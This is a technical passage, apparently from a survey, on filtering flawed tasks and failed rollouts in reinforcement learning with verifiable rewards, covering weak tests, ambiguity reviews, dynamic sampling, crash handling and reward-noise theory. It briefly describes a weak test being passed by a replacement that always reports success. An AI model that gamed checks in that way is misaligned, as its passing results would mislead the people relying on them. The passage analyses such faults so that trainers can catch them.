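When the same model instead learned from a larger model's attempts, including the failed ones, the verification function no longer determined which attempts to train on, and the gap between the two methods shrank to 2.1 points (32.2% against 30.1%). This fits the idea that better verification produced much of the earlier gain, but the two methods also propose tasks differently, and neither comparison isolates the filter's effect.

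*UI-Mate* tests for both kinds of error. A hard-negative probe changes a successful final state into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject. An alternative-positive probe reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the verifier should accept. The system also splits the verdict into a result for each requirement, so a failed probe can be traced to a particular check. It then tries to repair the environment, the reference, the verifier or an ambiguous instruction, and reruns the invariant and the probes after every change.

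One TMax task shows why known wrong solutions matter. It asks the model to replace an old program that compares version numbers, and the test checks that the replacement agrees with the original. But the original reports success for every input the model tried, including clearly false comparisons, so a replacement that always reports success got the full reward. Testing the original program against itself would not have exposed the fault, but a probe with one false comparison would have.

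The probes must also be correct. Most of the tests that a model wrote for Rajan failed on the official solution. Ambiguous wording makes correct probes harder to write. If the text asks for the second-largest number in [4, 4, 1], one probe writer may offer 1 as an alternative correct answer and another as a known mistake. Someone should check the wording before changing the test.

A substitute that takes less work is to drop tasks that a strong model never solves, as Cheng and colleagues did after 16 attempts. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only two attempts at each task that had passed an earlier review. This filter would very likely remove the upload task, since any solution that leaves the server alone fails. But with two attempts, a sound task that the model solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of being dropped.

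This filter counts a task as solved whenever the verifier accepts an answer, so it favours tasks with weak tests. Suppose that half of the tasks are sound and the model solves them 20% of the time, while the other half have weak tests that it passes 95% of the time. Keeping tasks with at least one success in two attempts retains 36% of the sound tasks and nearly all the weak ones, which raises the share of weak tasks from 50% to about 73%. A trainer who uses this filter needs a separate check for weak tests.

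### Reading the task against its tests

In the fourth step, the first to examine the text directly, a person or a model lists what the tests require and checks whether the text states or clearly implies each item. For example, OpenAI's audit described a task whose tests required the name `get_annotation`, which the text never mentioned. The task would fail this check even if every solution the trainer had tried happened to use that name.

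Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to screen tasks for ambiguity. The model read each task's text, tests and environment setup files, without running anything, and assigned one of eight verdicts. Under their rules, a task is ambiguous if the text leaves out something necessary, two equally reasonable readings lead to different outputs, and the tests accept only one of those outputs. A task is not ambiguous merely because it allows several methods.

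GPT-5.4 rated 35.8% of the TMax tasks as clean, compared with 10.1% of the tasks in TermiGen and 3.3% in TerminalTraj, two other collections of command-line tasks. In all three, the problem it flagged most often was weak tests.

Reading a task alongside its test works well for catching explicit contradictions. One TMax task tells the model to make a web server listen on `127.0.0.1:8080`, while the test accepts only the line `listen 8080;`. Numerical errors are harder to catch by reading, because the reviewer has to do the calculation to notice them. Another task gives the formula (1 − e^(−x)) · p for a probability. With x = 2.99 and p = 0.7, this comes to 0.664799, but the test expects 0.664815.

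For the upload task, the reviewer has to read the server's code as well as the text and the test, and notice the form field, because the text doesn't say how files arrive. The server and the test contradict each other, so adding a sentence to the instructions would not repair the task. One of the two has to change, and the simplest repair is to make the test send a form.

### How reliable the reviewers are

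To check GPT-5.4's verdicts, Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 of the tasks, 15 from each of the eight verdicts, without seeing what GPT-5.4 had chosen. The two models chose the same verdict for only 22.5% of the tasks, partly because one task can have several faults. But they agreed on whether a task was clean or defective for 100 of the 120 (83.3%).

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because two judges who assigned labels at random, at the same overall rates, would agree about 77% of the time. Seven of the eight verdicts are defects, so both models called most of the sample defective.

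Claude agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that it had called clean. The second sample is small, and the true rate of agreement on clean verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. Still, passing GPT-5.4's review is weak evidence that a task is sound, which matters because a filter keeps only the tasks that pass.

These are rates of agreement, not error rates, because no person labelled the tasks. Measured error rates for such reviewers are scarce. The closest figure so far comes from *Verus-SpecGym*, where GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. Those specifications were formal, so the rate may not apply to ordinary task descriptions.

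People can review a sample of each dataset instead of the whole dataset. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset for *Vero*, a set of 600,000 questions about images. They wanted fewer than 5% annotation errors, a single answer to each question, and answers that their reward functions could check. They kept 59 of the roughly 100 datasets that reached this stage.

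Checking 50 examples is enough to identify a bad dataset, but a dataset that passes may still have too many errors. If 10% of a dataset's answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has an 11% chance of containing two errors or fewer, which would meet the 5% limit.

Sarch and colleagues then had a large vision model judge every remaining question. It removed a question if the image didn't show what the question was about, the wording was vague, the text wasn't in English, the visible content didn't determine a single answer, or the answer needed more precision than the image allowed. The last criterion covers an ambiguity that is rare in code. For example, two people can read 41 and 42 from the same bar in a chart, and an exact comparison would reward only one of them.

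### Answers without a standard form

The last step removes tasks whose answers a program can't reliably compare. In *Vero*, a language model strips units and currency symbols from numerical answers, converts the numbers to decimals and reduces multiple-choice answers to a single letter. Except in the open-ended category of captions and instructions, the pipeline discards answers with several values, formulas that don't reduce to a number, and descriptions that need a judgement about meaning. Spatial and object-location tasks skip the step because their answers already have a fixed format.

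This prevents many false negatives, but like other restricted formats it rules out whole kinds of question. Dropping the units can also make a clear answer ambiguous unless the question names the unit, since 500 m and 0.5 km become 500 and 0.5. Trainers should therefore review the text again after standardising answers.

The upload task would pass this step because a status code is already in standard form and is trivial to compare with the expected one. Of the five steps, only the third and fourth are likely to detect the fault whatever the reference solution looks like.

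### Did filtering improve the trained models?

Yao and colleagues combined GPT-5.4's review with its two attempts at each task. The review left about 5,200 of the TMax tasks, and the attempts removed roughly a third of those, leaving about 3,500. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these tasks and compared it with one trained on 3,500 random tasks from the same collection. The table gives scores out of 100 on four benchmarks of command-line work:

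| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Random tasks | Filtered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Lite | 11.3 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 18.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

Training on the filtered tasks improved scores by 1.7 points more on average than training on random tasks. But the random tasks still produced about three quarters of the total gain, even though GPT-5.4 classified nearly two thirds of TMax as defective. Either many of the defects do little harm in training, or GPT-5.4 classifies too many tasks as defective.

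The 1.7-point difference can't be attributed entirely to better rewards. The filtered set also excludes tasks that GPT-5.4 never solved, so it is easier and probably gives a small model more tasks it can learn from. The model trained on filtered tasks also received a penalty for repeating nearly the same command, which improved results in a separate experiment. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the model trained on random tasks received the same penalty. With three seeds per model, the difference is about twice its standard error, so chance could also explain it.

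A second comparison used four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, training on the filtered tasks produced gains 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than training on the full TMax collection, even though the filter kept less than 30% of the tasks. However, the figures for the full collection come from the TMax developers' own report, and Yao and colleagues ran their tasks in local containers instead of the original sandbox service. Anthropic found that infrastructure can shift scores by several points, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect either.

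*Vero* provides a cleaner test, because Sarch and colleagues applied the two filters separately to the training data for one 7-billion-parameter model:

| Question type | Unfiltered | Questions filtered | Answers filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Science and mathematics | 45.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Space and action | 56.3 | 58.2 | not applied |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
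| Locating and counting | 54.7 | 54.1 | not applied |

Filtering out ambiguous questions left the mean of the five scores unchanged at 55.8, because a gain of 1.9 points on spatial questions roughly cancelled a loss of 1.8 on science and mathematics. Sarch and colleagues kept the filter because they judged that the largest gains outweigh the small losses, but the loss on science and mathematics is nearly as large as the biggest gain. Filtering the answers looks better, with a gain of 2.1 points on knowledge questions and almost no change elsewhere. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or less mean little.

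It is unclear why science suffered, but the reviewing model may have removed difficult questions along with ambiguous ones. It was used to check whether the visible content determines a single answer, and a medical image or geometry diagram may do so only for someone who knows the subject.

Choosing whole datasets carefully had a larger effect. On science and mathematics, the selected datasets raised scores by 4.6 points, while a random sample from all the candidates lowered them by 0.2. On charts, the difference was smaller: the selected datasets raised scores by 3.4 points and the random sample by 2.5. Dataset size and image resolution also influenced the selection, so these differences reflect more than the removal of ambiguity.

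### What agreement among models costs

Most of these steps keep a task only if a model passes its tests or two models approve its text. A task that fails may be ambiguous, or it may be hard and one of the models got it wrong.

Filtering may be worthwhile even if it removes some sound tasks. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on only about 800 filtered tasks from two of eight subject areas, its score on a held-out set rose from 32.3% to 49.2%. Training on all eight areas raised it to 53.9%. But the held-out tasks had passed the same filter, including the requirement that GPT-5.4 could solve them. The experiment therefore can't show what a model loses when its training never includes tasks beyond the filtering model's ability. That loss matters most to developers trying to train a model stronger than the one they filter with.

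Faults that all the models overlook are a bigger problem, because adding reviewers doesn't remove them. Suppose that 20% of tasks are faulty, and that each reviewer approves 80% of the sound tasks and 30% of the faulty ones. After one review, 8.6% of the remaining tasks are faulty. If a second reviewer makes independent mistakes, the share falls to 3.4%. If it approves the same faulty tasks as the first but makes independent mistakes on the sound ones, the share rises to 10.5%, because the second review removes only sound tasks.

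Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Models learn from much of the same text and can share an assumption. One TMax task is to find the strongest frequency in a numerical version of a DNA sequence. The test accepts only position 10,000, on the assumption that the basic repeat frequency must be the strongest. A reviewer who finds this plausible would approve the test. But the computed spectrum peaks at position 50,000, with a magnitude of about 1,311 compared with 322 at position 10,000.

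Execution can settle a dispute like this one, but not a dispute over what the text means. *UI-Mate* sends flagged tasks to repair instead of discarding them, so a sound but difficult task may still be used. For the same reason, a trainer with a few hours of expert time should probably use it on tasks that the models disagree about or never solve, plus a random sample of those they all approve, to find faults that every model misses.

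## Excluding doubtful tasks and failed runs during training

Filtering before training can miss a fault that appears only after thousands of attempts, and it can't stop a server from crashing during a rollout. Many trainers therefore also filter during training, excluding whole tasks or single rollouts from updates.

### Dropping groups that all pass or all fail

Dynamic sampling is a gate on tasks that comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) gives the rule for a group of G rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1:

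$$0 < \sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i < G$$

The trainer keeps a group only if it contains at least one success and one failure. Any other group has advantages of zero and would only take up a place in the batch.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve times as many tasks as a training step needs and generates a group of 16 answers to each. It then fills the batch with groups whose answers received differing rewards, and any places left over contribute nothing. This avoids spending compute on groups with identical rewards during the update, but not on generating them.

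A task's chance of passing the gate depends on its pass rate p and the number of rollouts n. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability of a mixed group, assuming independent rollouts, as

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

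*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard tasks, dynamic sampling amplifies the penalty for wrong answers much more than the reward for right ones. Nearly every right answer to a hard task is in a group that also has wrong answers, whereas most wrong answers are in groups that fail entirely and have an advantage of zero. Discarding those groups raises the average penalty for a wrong answer. At a pass rate of 5% and with eight rollouts per group, a wrong answer has a 30% chance of being in a group with a right one, so the average penalty becomes about 3.3 times as large. If an overly strict test rejects most of the correct answers to a task, dynamic sampling amplifies the penalty on those answers too.

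Pu, Li and colleagues kept every task and used larger groups of rollouts instead. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps. With 32 rollouts per task, the trained model completed 79.5% of one set of test tasks. With eight, it completed 63.1%, although that run also generated only a quarter as many rollouts in total. Leaving the hardest tasks out of training lowered the score from 79.5% to 73.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the 6-point drop suggests that discarding rarely solved tasks can remove some of the most useful ones.

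### Why a pass rate doesn't reveal ambiguity

If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, and no rollout ever passes, dynamic sampling correctly drops the task. But it would usually also drop a sound task that the model solves 1% of the time, because all eight rollouts fail on such a task 92% of the time. Distinguishing a 1% pass rate from zero takes about 300 attempts, and the model may have improved by then.

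Random rewards are the opposite problem, because the gate prefers them. If a task's verdict is a coin flip, a group of eight is mixed 99% of the time. Take a pool in which 5% of the tasks have coin-flip verdicts and the model solves each of the others 5% of the time. After dynamic sampling, coin-flip tasks make up about 13% of the groups in the batch. (The proposer in self-play has a similar incentive to write unpredictable programs.)

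Some systems favour tasks with intermediate pass rates even more. *DARE* (2026) estimates each task's failure rate d and samples most often near d = 0.5, where the variance of the reward, d(1 − d), is largest. If the sampling probability were proportional to this variance, the trainer would choose a task graded by coin flip 5.3 times as often as a task with a pass rate of 5%. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) selects questions with intermediate pass rates before reinforcement learning begins, which also favours questions with random verdicts.

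Ambiguous wording can also produce an intermediate pass rate. When the task is to find the second-largest number in [4, 4, 1], half of the rollouts might remove duplicates and half might not. The test accepts only one reading, so half of the rollouts pass and the update favours that reading. As training continues, the model learns which reading passes, the pass rate climbs, and the task eventually drops out because every rollout passes. A chart of the pass rate would look the same if the model were learning to solve a sound problem.

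Moving towards harder tasks as the model improves doesn't avoid these faults. *iCoder-27B* (2026), about a model that writes hardware designs and code for graphics processors, sorts tasks into four bands by success rate and re-sorts them during training. Training starts mainly with tasks the model passes more than half the time and shifts towards those it passes less than half the time. The lowest band, from 0% to 25%, will contain the hardest sound tasks and those with nearly impossible tests. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) illustrates the risk with an experiment on image classification. It gave 20% of the training images random labels and found that methods which select examples by their loss kept returning to the mislabelled images, because the loss on those stayed high.

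*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) directly tested whether dynamic sampling filters out errors in RLVR. None of the recent algorithms it used to train on noisy data, including two with dynamic sampling, mitigated the damage, although the paper described it as plausible that discarding uniform groups would remove some failures caused by noise.

### Signals that could separate hard tasks from faulty ones

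A trainer needs some information besides the pass rate. The table gives the results to expect from three possible signals:

| Task | Pass rate | Same answer graded twice | Second, independent verifier | Pass rate as the model improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but hard | Low | Same verdict | Agrees | Rises, perhaps late |
| Impossible test | Zero | Same verdict | Disagrees on correct answers | Flat |
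| Random verdict | Intermediate | Verdict often changes | Often disagrees | Flat |
| Ambiguous text, fixed test | Often intermediate | Same verdict | Disagrees if it reads the text differently | Rises as the model learns the test's reading |

Regrading is the easiest to interpret, because a changed verdict on an unchanged answer proves that the check isn't repeatable. It also takes fairly little compute, since the model doesn't have to generate new answers. If a test wrongly fails one run in ten, regrading eight correct rollouts once each would change at least one verdict about 80% of the time. Yan and colleagues regraded patches to check their reused sandboxes, but their result doesn't show how well a trainer could use changed verdicts to exclude tasks during a run.

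Disagreement between verifiers can expose errors that repeat every time, unless the verifiers share them. But verifiers may also disagree because one of them is bad. In Xin's comparison of mathematics checkers, spaces and punctuation caused most of one checker's false rejections, so a rule that dropped every disputed task would have discarded many sound ones. It makes more sense to correct the verdict if the cause is formatting, and to suspend the task if the two verifiers assume different requirements. Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison between two model reviewers, but these reviewed the text and tests of tasks before training.

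A flat pass rate takes the most data to establish. At a pass rate of one half, the result of a single group of eight rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. To detect a rise of 20 points at roughly twice the standard error, a trainer would need about seven groups from early in training and seven from late. The AppWorld run had enough groups for this because it used the same 90 tasks in each of its 90 steps. Pu, Li and colleagues also trained a model on 5,639 software-repair tasks, with 16 rollouts each time a task came up. That run went through the tasks only about three times, too few to recognise a flat pass rate on any single task.

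Even with enough data, a task's pass-rate curve can be misleading. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed individual tasks and found that those with similar pass rates could differ greatly in how they affected learning and how training on them failed. A sound task's pass rate may also stay flat because the model lacks knowledge it needs. A trainer could set aside tasks with flat pass rates and regrade a few answers before deciding whether to exclude them, but would still miss ambiguous tasks whose pass rates rise.

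### Failures of the model and failures of the machine

The other kind of gate removes individual rollouts. When a rollout ends without a verdict, the cause may be the model's code or the system running it. Pu, Li and colleagues give a reward of 0 if the model's program loops forever or exceeds its own memory limit. They exclude the rollout if the server classifies the failure as a system fault, for instance because a process died or another rollout on the same machine used up the memory.

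*iCoder-27B* uses a fixed list of infrastructure errors. The system retries a rollout only if its error is on the list, and excludes the rollout if the retry also fails to give a verdict. Any other failure counts against the model. In one integration, the test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's hardware design. This error belongs on the list because the program had not yet tested the design.

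*LEGO-RL* makes it easier to tell set-up failures from the model's own failures by stopping a task as soon as its set-up fails, before the model has done any work. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues define a reward that is 0 whenever the rollout fails to submit a patch, whatever the reason.

Some infrastructure faults do not cause a crash. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a sandbox fault after which roughly the next 40 steps of a rollout returned empty observations. The model can continue after such a fault and receive an ordinary grade, so a filter that checks only for crashes and missing verdicts would not exclude the rollout.

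Attributing a server fault to the model may give a good answer a 0, while attributing the model's own fault to the server removes a penalty and can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose that four of eight rollouts use a method that needs a lot of memory, and two of them succeed while two crash the server. The other four use a more careful method, with three successes and one wrong answer. Scoring the crashes as 0 gives success rates of 50% and 75%, so the update favours the careful method. Excluding the crashes raises the first rate to 100%, so the update favours the method that crashes. Pu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is a heuristic, and say they know of no exact method for an agent that runs arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes.

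### One crash among eight correct rollouts

Suppose that all eight rollouts of a task are correct. With no fault, every reward is 1 and the group has no effect on the model. Now a server crash destroys one rollout before the verifier can grade it, and the trainer scores it as 0. The mean falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so

$$A_{\text{lost}} = \frac{0 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{1 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx +0.38$$

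The update makes one correct answer much less probable and seven equally correct answers slightly more probable, although the group contains no information about which is better. Dynamic sampling makes this worse because it drops a group if all eight answers receive a 1 but keeps it if one of them is falsely marked as a failure.

The trainer can instead compute the advantages with the false 0 included and then mask the lost rollout, so that its tokens don't enter the update. Or it can remove the rollout first and compute the mean and standard deviation from the other seven. The table shows both options, along with a second group in which four rollouts are correct, four are wrong, and the crash destroys one of the correct ones:

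| Treatment | Eight correct, one lost | Four correct and four wrong, one correct rollout lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | Lost −2.65, others +0.38 | Lost −0.77, correct +1.29, wrong −0.77 |
| Score as 0, then mask | Others +0.38 | Correct +1.29, wrong −0.77 |
| Remove, then normalize | No update | Correct +1.15, wrong −0.87 |

Masking removes the large penalty on the lost answer but leaves the false 0 in the mean. The remaining advantages therefore no longer sum to zero, and in the first group all seven are positive. Removing the rollout before normalization avoids this. Pu, Li and colleagues remove excluded rollouts before scoring for the same reason, and leave those rollouts' tokens out of the denominator of the loss.

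*iCoder-27B* marks ungraded rollouts with −1, a value outside its range of real rewards, and excludes them before computing the mean and standard deviation. If the −1 were treated as an ordinary reward, the lost rollout in the group with four wrong answers would have an advantage of −1.89, compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer. In the group of eight correct rollouts, −1 would have the same effect as 0, because normalization removes the difference in scale.

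Another option is to replace each missing reward with the group's mean reward. This keeps the mean correct but, as *iCoder-27B* points out, makes the standard deviation too small and so inflates the other rollouts' advantages. In a group of eight, the inflation is about 7% with one rollout missing and 41% with four missing.

Larger groups are more likely to lose a rollout to a crash. If the system loses 2% of rollouts at random, about 15% of groups of eight and 48% of groups of 32 lose at least one. In an otherwise correct group of 32, a single rollout wrongly scored 0 has an advantage of −5.57.

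The problem also grows as the model improves. Late in the AppWorld run, the average training reward was above 0.99, so fewer than one rollout in a hundred failed. If the system had also lost 2% of the rollouts to server faults and scored them as 0, those faults would have made up at least two thirds of the apparent failures the model learned from.

### The AppWorld study, ClawGym II and Code-A1

In the AppWorld study, runs levelled off near 47% of tasks completed before Pu, Li and colleagues made their servers reliable. Otherwise similar runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. That gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any single change to the training method that they tested.

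However, the new servers did more than exclude faulty rollouts. They also limited each worker's memory, restarted unhealthy workers and kept concurrent rollouts from corrupting each other's data. The researchers can't separate the effect of fewer false zeros from that of fewer lost rollouts. They also didn't record how many rollouts they excluded or train a model with those rollouts scored as 0, so it is unknown how much the exclusion contributed to the gain. The improvement in *KAT-Coder-V2.5* after its developers repaired their sandboxes leaves the same question open.

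Their software-repair run instead gave −0.2 for a crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that couldn't be applied, and 0 for a patch that failed its tests. This gives the model a reason to submit something testable. But the listed rule doesn't separate crashes by cause, and any server fault that received −0.2 would have scored lower than a wrong patch.

In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents through existing agent programs such as Claude Code, running each rollout in its own remote sandbox. They exclude rollouts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a connection error or a failed start, from both the advantage calculation and the update. They also stop rollouts at a wall-clock limit. Training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps and raised one model's average benchmark score by 10 to 15 points, depending on the agent program. There is no comparison run without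 the exclusions.

Song and colleagues use another filter to discard rollouts that split into too many separate branches of model calls, because such branching usually means repeated or failed generation. This keeps corrupted records out of the update, but the model may have caused the problem itself, and it receives no penalty for the behaviour that led to it.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose bugs in those programs. If a sandbox execution fails, the system waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to five times. Samples that still get no response receive a reward of 0. The researchers state that this makes their advantage zero, because the samples in a group then share the same reward.

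That reasoning holds only if the failure affects the whole group. If seven rollouts receive a grade and one doesn't, the rule produces the −2.65 from the crash example. Their sandbox design makes a shared failure more likely because it combines all the executions of a training step into a single request. When that request fails, entire groups should fail together, and the zeros cancel out. A trainer who copied the rule but sent each program to the sandbox separately would lose this protection.

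### When the lost runs are long or hard

Removing a crashed rollout before normalization is harmless on average if crashes are random, but often they aren't. A long rollout gives a server more time to fail, and one that moves large files or starts many processes is more likely to hit a limit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) warns that false zeros correlate with the model's behaviour, so they bias learning in a particular direction as well as adding noise.

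Suppose a model can solve a task by a short method that succeeds 60% of the time or by a long one that succeeds 80% of the time. The server loses 30% of the long rollouts and none of the short ones. If the trainer scores lost rollouts as 0, the long method's measured success rate drops to 56%, and training favours the worse method. If the trainer removes lost rollouts instead, the measured rate stays at 80%, but the model learns from fewer examples of the long method.

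This correction fails when correct rollouts are more likely to be lost than wrong ones, perhaps because wrong ones end early. Suppose the long method's true success rate is 70%, and the server loses half of the correct rollouts and none of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 rollouts, 35 correct and 30 wrong ones remain, so the measured success rate is 54%. The short method again looks better at 60%, even though the trainer removed every lost rollout before normalization.

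If hard tasks take longer, removing failed runs also shrinks their groups. With a pass rate of 5%, losing four of eight rollouts cuts the chance of a mixed group from 34% to about 19%. The hard task then affects training less often and may look like one the model can't solve.

Retrying doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If the crash came during grading, the verifier can grade the same answer again. But if the crash destroyed the rollout, the model has to start over, and a short attempt may replace a long one. Retrying until an attempt survives favors short attempts.

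Rollouts that reach a length limit can also be excluded, although the model usually caused the failure. Deng and colleagues drop these rollouts when they train models with 30 billion parameters or more, to stop the models' output format from breaking down. The model is then not penalised for running too long. Scoring the rollouts as 0 would penalise this, but it would also penalise sound reasoning that needed a little more space.

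The right choice depends on what the long rollouts contain. In *iCoder-27B*, the average reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to 0.03 for medium-length ones and 0.02 near the limit. None of the longest responses earned the full reward, and many repeated the same reasoning or code, so cutting them off probably did little harm. The choice rarely arose in the AppWorld run, where on average only 0.18% of rollouts reached the length limit.

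Limits on task length can do more damage without anyone noticing. An early limit in *iCoder-27B* removed only a few training tasks but discarded more than two thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, a hardware-design benchmark. Training ran normally, and the reported score covered only the shortest designs. Allowing longer prompts restored the missing tasks.

Trainers can look for such biases by recording how many rollouts they exclude for each task, length and cause. They can also compare the model with a second one trained with every excluded rollout scored as 0, as Pu, Li and colleagues say they would like to do. The rules in *iCoder-27B* stop the training run when too many rollouts lack a verdict, so that developers can repair the sandbox before the model learns from the rollouts that remain.

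## How remaining reward errors affect what the model learns

Some wrong rewards get past every filter. For example, when a test suite accepts a program that fails on an untested input, the rollout looks normal. There is equally good evidence that such errors often do little harm and that they can ruin a model. In one set of experiments, models learned almost as well when the trainer inverted the rewards of one group in five. In another, a fault that at first affected very few answers reduced a model's success rate on a task from a fifth to almost zero.

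### What theory predicts for random errors

The easiest errors to analyse are random ones, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − ρ₁ (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability ρ₀ (the false positive rate). The difference between the two is

$$J = (1 - \rho_1) - \rho_0$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. If a verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, J is negative.

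J is also the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one, and it doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. In the earlier example of a hard task with 5 correct rollouts in 100, about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. But a correct answer always gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.1 on average, so J is still 0.9 and the update usually favours correct answers.

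In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) turn this into an equation for training. Let w be the probability that the model answers a task wrongly. Group normalization divides the difference in average reward by the standard deviation σ, so the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by J/σ. In the simplest case, w then changes over training time t as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2, \qquad \sigma(w)^2 = q(1-q), \quad q = (1-\rho_1) - Jw$$

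where η is the learning rate and q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, w falls towards zero however noisy the rewards are. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. Noise with a positive J therefore affects the rate of learning but not its fate. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

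They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise in the rewards. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, but the noisy runs didn't match the run with clean rewards within two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

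The equation offers a possible reason for the gap between the last two scores, although the following calculation isn't from the paper. Suppose the model solves a task 5% of the time and J is 0.7. If all the errors are false negatives, the model improves at 83% of the speed it would have with clean rewards. If they are all false positives, it improves at only 32%. Nearly all answers to a hard task are wrong, so false positives add a lot of variance, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do on hard tasks. On a task that the model solves 95% of the time, the two figures swap.

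False negatives can make learning much slower. Late in training, the equation predicts that w shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only 1/t with them. Reducing errors from 4% to 1% then requires quadrupling the total training time instead of doubling it.

The result assumes that updates are small, and the equation ignores the chance variation from sampling only a few rollouts. The model also has to solve the task occasionally, because otherwise there is no correct answer to reinforce. The simple version has no penalty for drifting from the original model. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, the model settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training alone may not close the gap. Real verifiers are most likely to violate the assumption that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

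### Inverting a whole group of rewards

Plesner and colleagues mainly study one special kind of random error. With probability p, the trainer inverts every reward in a group, so each r becomes 1 − r. The mean becomes 1 − r̄ and the standard deviation s stays the same, so the new advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{s} = -A_i$$

The group keeps its advantages with probability 1 − p and has them reversed with probability p, which gives an average of

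$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i$$

At p = 0.2, the average advantage is 60% of its original size and has the right sign. At p = 0.5, it is zero. This agrees with the theory, since both error rates equal p, which makes J = 1 − 2p.

Flipping each rollout's reward independently gives the same J as inverting whole groups but does more damage. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 with clean rewards. At p = 0.1, inverting whole groups lowers its average advantage to 2.12, while independent flips lower it to about 1.86.

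The difference is greater when all eight rollouts are wrong. If the whole group's rewards are inverted, eight zeros become eight ones, every advantage stays at zero, and the model learns nothing from the verifier's error. If rewards flip independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer gets a 1, and the update then reinforces it. Measuring a verifier's error rates is not enough to tell whether its errors are independent or affect whole groups.

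### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows the error rates, it can try to undo the noise. For random errors, the average observed reward R̃ of an answer with true reward R* is ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R*. Cai and colleagues solve this for the true reward to get what they call the backward correction:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the denominator is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 1.286, and an observed 0 becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ −0.143. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although the individual corrected rewards are still wrong.

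Ordinary group normalization cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean removes the shift by ρ₀ and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.7. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update. The correction also becomes unstable when J is small. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes 6 and a reward of 0 becomes −4, so a single wrong verdict has a large effect.

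Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1. With the same error rates as before (0.2 for false negatives and 0.1 for false positives), these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the update penalizes only wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones.

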